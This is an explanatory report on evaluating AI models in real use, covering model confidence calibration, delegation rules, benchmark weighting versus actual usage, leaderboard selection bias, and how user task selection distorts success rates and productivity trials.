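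More recent work suggests that users can't fully trust a model's stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who trusted these estimates would give the models too many hard tasks and too few easy ones. The study also found that models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's, which worsened their calibration. A developer might therefore get a better estimate by presenting a model's answer back to it as the user's.

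### Rules and examples

A user sees a model's confidence in an answer only after she has handed over the task. She must also make a new decision each time, which is impractical if she has thousands of small tasks. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2022) had people write rules in advance for where to trust a model that moderated online comments. They ran a randomized experiment with two datasets, one similar to the model's training data and one different, and concluded that such rules are a promising way to improve on the model's performance.

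The owner could use the same method. She might let the model answer emails that confirm an appointment, and answer any that mention a refund herself. A rule like this lets her use her scattered experience to define a group of tasks, then compare the model's success rate on them with her deployment threshold. The rule works only if the model's failures follow a pattern she can describe, and she has to check it again after each update.

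Examples can also teach people where a model works, if its failures follow a pattern. Bansal and colleagues report that players of the Marvin game found it easier to learn where Marvin failed when the failures depended on fewer features and had no random element. A few examples would be enough to show players that Marvin fails on every blue square, but if it failed at random on only some of them, many more examples would give players little more than a rough failure rate.

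Gans's account of learning also suggests which examples to show people. On her own, the owner sees results only for the tasks she already delegates, which are the ones she is most certain about. A company that wants people to benefit from a new version would do better to show them tasks they have stopped delegating, or tasks just beyond those they trust the model with, and to include failures as well as successes. Showing only impressive successes would teach people to delegate too much.

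### Asking the model before handing over the task

A user could also ask the model whether it will succeed before she gives it a task. Unlike confidence in a finished answer, this forecast can directly affect which tasks she gives it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested such forecasts in Llama, GPT and Claude models. Each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately attempted them. Every model overestimated its success, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among the Claude models.

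A model's overconfidence does less harm than it seems to if its ratings still rank tasks well by their chance of success. Suppose tasks a model rates at 95% succeed 80% of the time, and tasks it rates at 85% succeed 50% of the time. An owner who hands over tasks with at least a 60% chance of success will hand over both kinds if she believes the ratings, but only the first kind once she has learned the actual rates. Learning how to convert the ratings into actual success rates is much less work than learning the model's failures task by task, though an update to the model may change the conversion.

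Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models correct themselves. They offered each model nine work contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and showed it the results of its earlier contracts before each decision. Success earned $1 and failure lost $1. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those the model could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

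Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut the share of contracts it accepted to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profits stayed close to zero. Sonnet 3.5 improved mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and got no better at telling good ones from bad ones. All the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, so they lost money because those estimates were too high. A user with the same beliefs would have lost money in the same way.

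In a third experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer software repairs and gave a new forecast after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the work went on, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reason at length did no better than the others. A user who plans to stop a long task when the model's confidence drops may therefore never see it drop.

Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the first two experiments so that the models couldn't solve the task before giving a forecast. Because of this and the models' age, the results may not apply to current models. The experiments also had no human participants, so they don't show whether users would do better to rely on a model's forecast than on their own guess.

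### When software chooses the model

Users can increasingly choose between models or settings, such as a fast mode and a slower one that reasons at length. Gans works out when the slower mode is worth its extra cost. In this part of Gans's model, reasoning adds a second, imperfect estimate of the answer, which lowers the error most where it was highest. A user who can see the error on each task should use the fast mode where the error is low and reasoning where it is moderate to high. If reasoning can't make the tasks with the highest error safe enough, she should do those herself.

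On the bridge, with a tolerance of 1, suppose that reasoning costs 0.2 per task and that its extra estimate has an error variance of 1. Reasoning is then worth using wherever the fast mode's error is above 0.56. The user would use reasoning for the middle 6.8 metres of each long span and fast mode everywhere else, including the short spans. Every task on the bridge would then be worth handing over, even those in the middle of the long spans, which she would otherwise have done herself. But if she can't see the errors, she has to choose one mode for everything, so she either uses reasoning on easy tasks where it isn't worth the cost or goes without it on hard ones.

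A company can choose the model for her with a router, a program that estimates how hard each request is and sends it to one of several models. If the estimates are good, she gets much of the benefit of knowing where each model works without having to learn it. She still decides which tasks to bring to the assistant.

Routing also makes it harder to learn from experience. If a weak model writes one reply and a strong one the next, the owner may wrongly attribute the difference to the emails. The mix of tasks each model receives also depends on the router as well as on people's beliefs, so a strong model that gets only the hardest requests could show a lower success rate than a weak one. It makes more sense for evaluators to measure human-deployed performance for the whole assistant, and to measure it again when the router changes, even if the models stay the same.

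## How far are benchmarks from real use, and does closing the gap change the ranking?

To make a benchmark resemble real use, an evaluator has to know what people ask for. The best evidence is the stored conversations between people and deployed models. AI companies hold most of these conversations and mainly publish the total in each category, after a language model has sorted them.

### What people ask for

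OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages sent to ChatGPT from personal accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that the data draw on a million messages a month. Over that period, work-related requests fell from 51.6% of the total to 32.2%, and writing requests fell from 34.1% to 21.4%. Practical guidance is now the largest topic at 28.1%, while coding help accounts for 4.6% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). Among Americans' work requests, the most common is help with decisions, at 21.6% (Rijo, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, 2026).

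These figures leave out company accounts, minors, and people who opted out or deleted their accounts. They also leave out Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing over longer jobs such as writing software. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. Some of the fall in work requests may therefore come from people moving their work to products that Signals doesn't count.

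Different groups of Claude users ask for different things. Anthropic found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on the Claude website in February 2026 and nearly half of the requests sent by customers' own software in November 2025. The second figure excludes software that reaches Claude through other companies' services.

The mix also depends on when someone measures it. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on the Claude website and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Anthropic (2026) later began sampling every day and found that personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Weights taken from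 one week of records, as in Anthropic's earlier reports, therefore depend partly on which week was sampled.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* offers a check from outside the companies. It analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 that adults in the United States had agreed to share. Health was the most common of 28 main subjects, at 10.2% of conversations. A program that checked every conversation for anything about health, including emotional support, found it in 22%. An evaluator could therefore justify giving health a weight of either a tenth or a fifth. The sample excludes people outside the United States and anyone unwilling to share their conversations, who may well ask about different things.

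None of these sources gives outsiders the actual requests they would need to test a model, so they mostly rely on two public collections. WildChat now has 3.2 million conversations from free chat services running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. LMSYS-Chat has a million, from a demonstration of an early open model called Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that public datasets skew towards casual use, which is unsurprising, since someone with confidential work has good reason to avoid a free service that publishes conversations. The requests also reflect what people thought worth asking models that are now very old.

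### What benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares benchmarks with the US labour market. It covers 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, for agents, which are models that work through a job in several steps using tools such as a web browser. GPT-5 matched each task in a sample of 10,288 to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks.

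Most benchmark effort goes into computing and mathematics, mainly programming. Management accounts for only 1.4% of the mapped examples and legal work for 0.3%, although the study estimates that 88% of managers' work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to state and check. This is plausible, because it is easier to test code automatically than to assess whether a reorganisation was wise. They also acknowledge that better programming may help with work in other fields.

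The study puts computing and mathematics at 7.6% of US employment, which is probably too high. Anthropic gives 4% for the same group of occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites Wang and colleagues but gives 3.5%. The lower figures make the mismatch even larger.

| Where | Share of computing or coding |
|---|---|
| Requests from customers' software to Claude, November 2025 | nearly 50% |
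| Tasks in the 43 agent benchmarks | 39.7% |
| Claude website, February 2026 | 35% |
| ChatGPT personal accounts, September 2026 | 4.6% |
| US employment | 3.5% to 7.6% |

OpenAI counts requests for coding help, while the others count everything that belongs to computing occupations. But the differences in the computing share are too large for these definitions to explain most of them. Agent benchmarks are far from the labour market and from what most ChatGPT users want, but their computing share is quite close to that on the Claude website.

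### Which use should the weights reflect?

An evaluator could aim to match the mix of tasks people give models today, the mix of all paid work, or the mix of work that models could usefully do. These targets give tasks very different weights.

Weights based on current use suit someone who wants to know how a model would handle today's requests, including recipes and homework. But they give almost no weight to tasks that people have never tried, or gave up on when models were worse. If a business owner stopped asking models to write her client emails last year, those emails are missing from this year's records, and a benchmark built from the records can't show her that models now write them well.

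Weights based on paid work would include management in proportion to its jobs or wages, but they would also include much physical work that no chatbot can do and leave out the two thirds of personal ChatGPT requests unrelated to work. An occupation's size also doesn't show what its members want from a model. In an Anthropic survey of Claude users, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. The respondents weren't a representative sample, but managers apparently use Claude mostly for things other than managing.

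To estimate what models could do, Wan and colleagues had a language model play a worker in each occupation. The simulated worker broke a task into steps, estimated how long each step takes, looked at a chatbot's answer to a request about the task, and estimated the minutes saved. By this method, models could save at least a quarter of the time on 7,159 tasks. For 79.4% of those tasks, Anthropic's records show little or no use of Claude. For example, an architect could have a model summarise the clauses of a construction contract.

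The 79.4% is a rough guess, because no real worker timed anything. After the need for physical presence, the study's simulated workers most often ran into obstacles such as private data, live interaction and company systems that a chatbot can't reach, so the figure doesn't only reflect workers being unaware of what models can do. A benchmark weighted by potential savings would be useful to a firm deciding what to try next, but the weights would depend on a model's estimate of what models can do.

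### How reweighting changes a ranking

Once an evaluator has chosen a target, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose two models have these success rates:

| | Coding | Writing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A leads by 0.78 to 0.72. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, B leads by 0.74 to 0.66. A's lead over B is

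Σₖ wₖ · (aₖ − bₖ),

where wₖ is the weight of category k and aₖ and bₖ are the two success rates. Here it is 0.20 times the weight of coding minus 0.15 times the weight of everything else, so A wins whenever coding makes up more than about 43% of the tasks.

The coding shares in the earlier table fall on both sides of that line. Coding makes up nearly half of the requests from customers' software that uses Claude, and at exactly half, A leads by 2.5 points. B leads by about 3 points at the Claude website's share of 35%, and by about 13 at ChatGPT's 4.6%. At the benchmarks' 39.7%, B leads by only about 1 point, a gap that few benchmarks are large enough to detect.

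If A had the higher success rate in every category, no weighting of the categories could put B ahead, but a different mix of tasks within a category could. Suppose A succeeds on 84% of emails and 60% of stories, and B on 70% of both. On a writing benchmark with equal numbers of each, A leads by 72% to 70%. If four in five of the users' writing requests are for stories, A's success rate on those requests is about 65%, and B leads. An evaluator who has only the overall writing score can't detect this, so broad categories such as "writing" or "practical guidance" can hide a reversal.

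Reweighting also can't add tasks that a benchmark lacks. The 0.3% for legal work in Wang and colleagues' data comes to about 58 mapped examples, spread over benchmarks with different rules. Even if someone had run the same model on all of them, a lawyer who counted only those examples would get a success rate with a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

### Benchmarks built from work

Wan and colleagues tried to fill such gaps with EconEvals, a set of benchmarks for the US economy. O*NET groups its 18,796 tasks into 2,087 detailed work activities, such as "Write computer programming code" or "Maintain medical records". The researchers searched 4.5 million public conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat and Chatbot Arena for requests that match each activity.

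Checking every conversation against every activity would have taken more than nine billion comparisons, so the researchers used a quick measure of similarity to pick 200 promising activities and the closest conversations for each. They then had language models check the matches in six rounds. They also removed homework, jokes and requests that no model could answer from the text alone. They checked 50 of the final matches by hand and agreed with 91%.

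The search found at least 50 requests for 143 activities, or 6.9% of the total. Wan and colleagues estimate that a full search would cost about 300 times as much and raise that share to 38.6%. So the public record has fewer than 50 usable requests for most kinds of paid work. The search also missed the two most common activities in Anthropic's records: modifying software to improve its performance and tutoring students who need extra help.

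For activities without enough real requests, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 mini play a worker and write a request that would save time on a task. They first asked for a request that would save nearly all the time, then accepted smaller savings until another model judged the request realistic and answerable. The benchmarks cover all 2,087 activities, but the team tested models on only 40 of them and on 43 occupations.

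The comparison covered ten models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but left out some expensive ones. A language model judged each answer as better than, worse than or equal to an answer by o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. The ranking was similar across most activities. On 37 of the 143 benchmarks made from real requests, one model was clearly ahead of all the others, and on 35 of those 37 it was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

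On 500 random public requests, gpt-oss-120b tied for first place. Sorting the requests by work activity turned that tie into a clear win, a slight change that may be due to sample size. The 143 benchmarks contain 7,150 requests in total, so they can detect much smaller differences than the 500 random requests can.

Two features of EconEvals weaken it as evidence about real use. First, its overall ranking weights every activity equally, so keeping medical records counts as much as writing code. These weights match neither current use nor employment. Second, its judge compares answers without a reference solution. If the judge is biased toward a certain style, such as long answers with many headings, a model that writes in that style will lead in every activity. Agreement between activities could then come from the judge's bias as well as from the models' abilities.

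The correlations point in the same direction. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings of n models by the difference d between each model's two positions:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1)).

When Wan and colleagues compared the synthetic and real benchmarks for the same activity, ρ between the two rankings averaged 0.67, which for ten models means that a model typically moves about 2.3 places. When they compared synthetic benchmarks for different activities, ρ averaged 0.86, or about 1.5 places. So changing where the requests came from altered the ranking more than changing the kind of work did. An evaluator who fills gaps with synthetic requests may therefore get a ranking that is consistent across activities but differs from the one real requests would give.

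The models differed most at instructing and advising, and least at checking things and keeping records. A cheap model can apparently handle record-keeping without much loss, but the choice of model matters more for advice, which is also a growing part of what people ask ChatGPT for at work.

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, takes its tasks from workers instead of conversations. OpenAI picked the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the knowledge occupations with the highest total pay in each, 44 in all. People with experience in those occupations wrote about 30 tasks for each, based on their own jobs, and each task requires a finished product such as a legal brief. Wang and colleagues found that the 220 public tasks touch 47.8% of O*NET's broad fields of work, and none of the other 42 benchmarks touches more. SWE-bench, a set of programming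 repairs, touches 13.0%.

Professionals compare the model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which. At the benchmark's release in September 2025, they rated work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in just under half of comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2, and today's leading models are newer. As scores approach 100%, they will separate the best models less and less, whatever weights are used.

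GDPval cost more than $500,000 by Wan and colleagues' rough estimate, while their synthetic requests covering nearly the same occupations cost less than $1,000. Scores on their synthetic benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores, and in most comparisons predicted them at least as well as general capability benchmarks did. Wan and colleagues concede that GDPval's tasks are better because they involve files, tools and complete pieces of work.

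### Letting users bring the tasks

Chatbot Arena, now run by a company called LMArena, lets its visitors choose the tasks. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, so how much each kind of task counts depends on how often visitors ask for it.

Arena visitors don't know which models will answer, so they can't choose a request to suit the model. Every model faces the same mix of requests on average, which makes the comparison fair but removes the effect of people's beliefs about particular models on what they ask. An arena rating is therefore a fixed-distribution score weighted by the requests of arena visitors, who may be unlike other users. It measures which answer people prefer, which isn't always the correct one.

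In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that the arena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. A company with more of the data can train its models on the kinds of request that arena visitors make.

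LMArena replied that its policy on testing before release had been public since 2024. It also objected that the critics' simulation assumed all of a company's versions were equally good. LMArena argued that if one version really is better, choosing it does not distort the rankings.

Each side is right about a different case. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated one will be overrated by about 20 points through luck. If the versions' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the winner will usually be one of the better versions and will be overrated by only about 6 points. Votes cast after the company chooses a version don't have this bias. The unequal access to data is harder to dismiss, because training on arena requests can raise a model's rating there without helping people who ask for other things.

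### Does one general ability decide the ranking?

Matching a benchmark to real use may matter little if some models are better than others at everything. Suppose each model has a single level of ability, and success in every category of task rises with it. The more able model then leads in every category, so changing the categories' weights would change the scores but not the ranking.

There is good evidence that language models have a strong general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) fits scores from many different benchmarks fairly well using one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark. Wan and colleagues found similar model rankings across 143 activities, which is also consistent with a general ability, although their judge may account for part of the similarity.

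But even when scores depend mostly on general ability, the ranking of the leading models, which people care about most, can change from one category to another. Suppose success in a category depends on general ability plus a special skill for that category, and that across all models general ability has a standard deviation of 3 and the special skill a standard deviation of 1. Scores in two categories then have a correlation of 9/10. Among only the leading models, whose general ability has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation falls to 1/2, even though the special skills vary as much as before. High correlations in studies that mix old and new, or small and large, models therefore don't help much in choosing between this month's best two.

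Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that after general capability, the next pattern in the scores separated models that are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Claude models were at one end, hence the name "Claudiness". A buyer who needs an agent could therefore reasonably rank two leading models in the opposite order from a buyer who needs a mathematics tutor.

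*The Benchmark Lottery* supports the same conclusion, since it found that the best-scoring model changed from one SuperGLUE task to another. This is weak evidence about current models, because the models tested were much less capable and small differences on single tasks can arise by chance.

Reweighting therefore probably changes the order of models a generation apart only rarely, but it may often change the order of close rivals.

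 Close rivals are the usual case for a buyer, since few people hesitate between a leading model and one from two years ago.

Even when the ranking stays the same, a model's score matters to anyone deciding which tasks to give it. In the example, Model A's score falls from 0.78 with the first set of weights to 0.66 with the second. If the business owner's deployment threshold is 0.7 and she can't tell her tasks apart, she should give A all of them under the first set of weights but none under the second, even if A is still the best model available.

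### What fixed weights leave out

Weighting benchmark tasks by real use still applies the same weights to every model, but people may bring different tasks to different models. In Anthropic's records of use on the Claude website, people used Opus, its most capable class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks. The ratio of developer tasks to tutoring tasks was therefore almost four times as high for Opus as for the other Claude models, so one set of weights for all Claude use would describe neither Opus nor the cheaper models well.

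What people ask for also changes as models gain new abilities. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests to make, find or analyse images and other media grew to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Their share had been rising since the start of the year, so the release may explain only part of the growth. Either way, a benchmark weighted by March usage would have underweighted these requests in the following months.

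Usage weights can favour the model whose users they come from. Suppose A's users bring it the mix with 60% coding, and B's users bring it the mix with 20%. A's maker tests both models on its own users' requests and finds that A leads by 0.78 to 0.72. B's maker does the same and finds that B leads by 0.74 to 0.66. Both results are correct. Each model scores higher than the other on the work its own users give it, perhaps because those users chose it for that work.

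In this example, human-deployed performance is 0.78 for model A and 0.74 for model B. The two scores use different weights, so A's 4-point lead doesn't mean B's users should switch. On their current requests, they would do 8 points worse with A.

A usage-weighted benchmark estimates only the first of the two sums that make up a new model's lead in use, the comparison on tasks people already bring to the old model. Replaying a company's stored conversations through the new model also estimates only that sum, because nobody has a record of the different tasks people will bring to the new model.

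## What do success rates in real use mean when people pick the tasks?

A company's stored conversations contain only the tasks people chose to bring to its model. Suppose a business owner has 100 tasks, half of them meeting notes and half client emails, and a model would get 90% of the notes and 30% of the emails right, or 60% of all the tasks. The owner roughly knows the model's strengths, so she gives it 45 of the notes and only 5 of the emails. On average, it gets 40.5 of the notes and 1.5 of the emails right, which makes 42 out of 50, or 84%. On the 50 tasks she keeps, it would have succeeded only 36% of the time.

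The 84% is the model's human-deployed performance. It describes how her current use is going, but it would mislead her if she used it to decide whether to hand over the other 50 tasks. The 24-point difference between 84% and 60% is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because a person picked the observed tasks instead of drawing them at random.

The size of the effect follows a simple formula. Write s(x) for the chance that a person brings task x and q(x) for the model's chance of getting it right. If all tasks count equally, then

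success on tasks brought − success on all tasks = Cov(s, q) / (average of s).

Cov(s, q) is the covariance, which is positive when people tend to bring the tasks that the model gets right. In the example, s is 0.9 for notes and 0.1 for emails, so its average is 0.5. The covariance is 0.12, and dividing it by 0.5 gives the 24 points.

The covariance can also be negative. An owner who writes notes quickly but struggles with emails might ask for 20 notes and 40 emails. The same model would then succeed on 30 of the 60 tasks, or 50%, and her records would make it look worse than it is. So we can't tell from a success rate in real use alone whether it overstates or understates how well the model would do on other tasks.

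### Two hours or nineteen?

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, published success rates for a week of Claude's use in November 2025. They sampled a million conversations from the Claude website and a million requests sent through the API, which customers use to connect their own software to Claude. Claude judged 67% of the website conversations successful, but only 49% of the API requests. On the website, it judged help with everyday personal tasks successful 78% of the time and software development 61%.

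They then compared these records with the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives every model the same set of tasks and records how long people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the November conversations, it was about 2 hours.

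To get a comparable figure from real use, Appel and colleagues had Claude estimate how long a professional would need for each request without AI. They averaged the times and success rates for each task in the O*NET catalogue and fitted a straight line to the averages. For API requests, success fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On the website, success fell so slowly that the line reached 50% only when they extended it to about 19 hours.

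Anthropic gives two reasons why the figures from use are much higher than METR's. Users bring tasks they expect to work, which is the selection effect. They can also break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way. Suppose a job has five steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Without correction, it completes the whole job 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the user notices each failure and asks once more, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole job 82% of the time.

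The records are a misleading guide to other work only because users chose the tasks. Users also broke up jobs and corrected mistakes, which takes time but would help even on randomly assigned tasks. Because users did both, nobody can tell from these records how much of the difference in success rates comes from each.

The kinds of task may also matter. METR (2026) warns that time horizons differ by orders of magnitude between fields. Its original tasks came mostly from software and research, and a follow-up found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. People use the Claude website for many things besides software, so the website's line might differ from METR's even if people picked their tasks at random.

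The 19-hour estimate is also sensitive to how quickly success falls with task length and to errors in judging success. The average website conversation involved about 3 hours of human work and succeeded 67% of the time. If success falls by 1 percentage point for each extra hour, it reaches 50% at 20 hours. If it falls by 1.5 points, it reaches 50% at about 14 hours, and if it falls by 0.7 points, at about 27. With a slope of 1 point per hour, overstating success by 5 points at every task length adds 5 hours to the estimate. Appel and colleagues checked their measures against human ratings on small samples and claim only "directional accuracy" for them. Claude's ratings of success also can't account for mistakes that users discover after the conversation.

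Even the 3.5-hour figure depends on how the requests are weighted. By Claude's estimate, the average API request would take a person 1.7 hours, and only 49% of requests succeeded. A least-squares line fitted to individual requests passes through that average point, so if it slopes down, it must cross 50% before 1.7 hours. The published line presumably crosses later because it weights each O*NET task equally, regardless of how many requests the task covers. Weighting each request equally might therefore put the API figure below METR's 2 hours instead of above it.

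Using fixed tasks avoids selection by users, but the evaluator still has to choose the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on the added tasks that call for judgement than on coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Every model would score lower on a suite with more such tasks.

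Appel and colleagues also point out that a better model might not do better on their graph, because people may give it harder versions of the same tasks. People also change how they work with models. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use Claude, since many now hand it long jobs to do on its own.

### Trials that missed the tasks AI does best

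People's habit of saving suitable tasks for AI can also make AI look less useful than it is. This seems to have happened in the second of METR's two trials with software developers.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Because the developers listed their tasks before the draw, the comparison was fair for those tasks, but it didn't cover work they had left off the list. METR (2026) reports that the developers overestimated AI's benefit to their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

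METR began the second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the trial's design. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

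In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they had withheld some tasks because they no longer wanted to risk being randomly assigned to work without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low, since the missing tasks and developers are those with the most to gain. That conclusion assumes developers have some idea where AI helps, which the first trial gives reason to doubt. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers a partial check. AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before the draw, that AI would save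 them at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This suggests that the predictions had some value, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation to bring out a large difference, and gives no margins of error.

TFD also roughly estimates the effect of the missing data. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those in the sample that gained most, the overall saving would be about 20%. But the missing tasks may be unlike anything in the sample. Suppose the submitted tasks would take 100 hours without AI and 94 with it, and the withheld ones would take 100 hours without AI and 10 with it, the ratio in the developer's example. AI would cut the total from 200 hours to 104, a saving of 48%, but the trial would still measure 6%.

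Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a more basic problem than withholding, because if people abandon the slowest tasks only when they have to work without AI, the remaining tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable, even though the assignment was fair. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

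### Time saved on tasks nobody would have done

Since developers are increasingly unwilling to work without AI, METR has estimated time savings from records of work done with it. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It used GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. These estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent, depending on the person.

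METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. GPT-5's time estimates were usually longer than those staff gave for 34 of the transcripts. The records also leave out the work staff did without Claude Code. In METR's example, a researcher who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall.

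People also take on new tasks because AI makes those tasks quick to do. One staff member reviewed eight pieces of finished work, and about half the time they were estimated to take without AI was for work this person would never have done by hand. The estimated time saved on such a task can be huge even if the task has little value.

METR (2026) shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the result. An engineer divides an eight-hour day between writing documents, which take 1 hour each, and making code changes, which take 5 hours each. AI cuts the time for a code change to 1 hour. If the value of her work is the square root of (documents × code changes), she does best by spending half the day on each, both before and after AI. She produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change a day before AI, and 4 of each afterwards.

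| What the evaluator compares | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time for her old day's work, without and with AI | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 67% |
| Value of a day's work, after and before AI | 4 ÷ 1.79 | 124% |
| Time for her new day's work, without and with AI | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 200% |

The gain in value falls between the two gains in time. METR argues that, under some simplifying assumptions, this order holds generally for people who know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. The order can reverse in practice, because someone who misjudges how much AI helps could spend more time on the wrong tasks. A usage record contains only the new tasks, so it can at best support the last row of the table.

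METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 is consistent with this. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of the work were between 1.4 and 2 times. The survey is weak evidence about the true gains, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and developers in the first trial had badly misjudged their own gains.

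### Filling in the missing tasks

An evaluator who knows how likely people were to bring each task can correct a success rate by weighting. Each observed task gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being in the record. In the opening example, each of the 45 notes has a weight of 1/0.9 and stands for 1.11 notes, while each of the 5 emails has a weight of 1/0.1 and stands for 10 emails. The weighted number of successes is

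40.5/0.9 + 1.5/0.1 = 45 + 15 = 60,

which is the correct figure for all 100 tasks.

As with benchmarks, weighting cannot make up for a kind of task that is missing altogether. It also gives imprecise estimates when people are very unlikely to give the model a certain kind of task. Here five emails have to represent fifty, so one lucky answer raises the estimate by 10 points, and the standard error is also about 10 points.

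Weighting also assumes that, within each kind of task, people don't pick the ones more likely to succeed. Suppose the owner can recognise the easiest emails, and the model gets four of the five she brings it right. The weighted estimate is then 85%, although the model would still succeed on only 60% of all her tasks. METR raises a similar objection to an Anthropic estimate of Claude's effect on productivity. The estimate applies the time saving on the requests Claude receives, about 80%, to whole O*NET tasks. But a person may use Claude only for the few translations where it helps most, and the saving across all the translating in her job would then be smaller.

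The chance that people give a task to AI is hard to estimate, because usage records don't list the tasks they kept for themselves. An evaluator would need another source, such as a diary in which workers write down each task before deciding whether to use AI.

An evaluator can bound the overall success rate with fewer assumptions. In the example, the model succeeds on 84% of the half of the tasks that the owner brings. If it failed on all the others, its overall success rate would be 42%, and if it succeeded on all of them, 92%. An evaluator who knows nothing about the other half can't narrow this range. Its width always equals the share of tasks that people don't bring, so if they bring one task in ten, it is 90 points wide.

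If the evaluator assumes that the model would do no better on the tasks people keep for themselves than on those they bring, the upper limit of the range falls from 92% to 84%. The assumption is plausible for an owner who gives the model her easiest work, but wrong for one who gives it only what she can't do herself. Outsiders can't calculate even the wider range for Claude, because Anthropic's records don't show what share of their tasks people bring to it.

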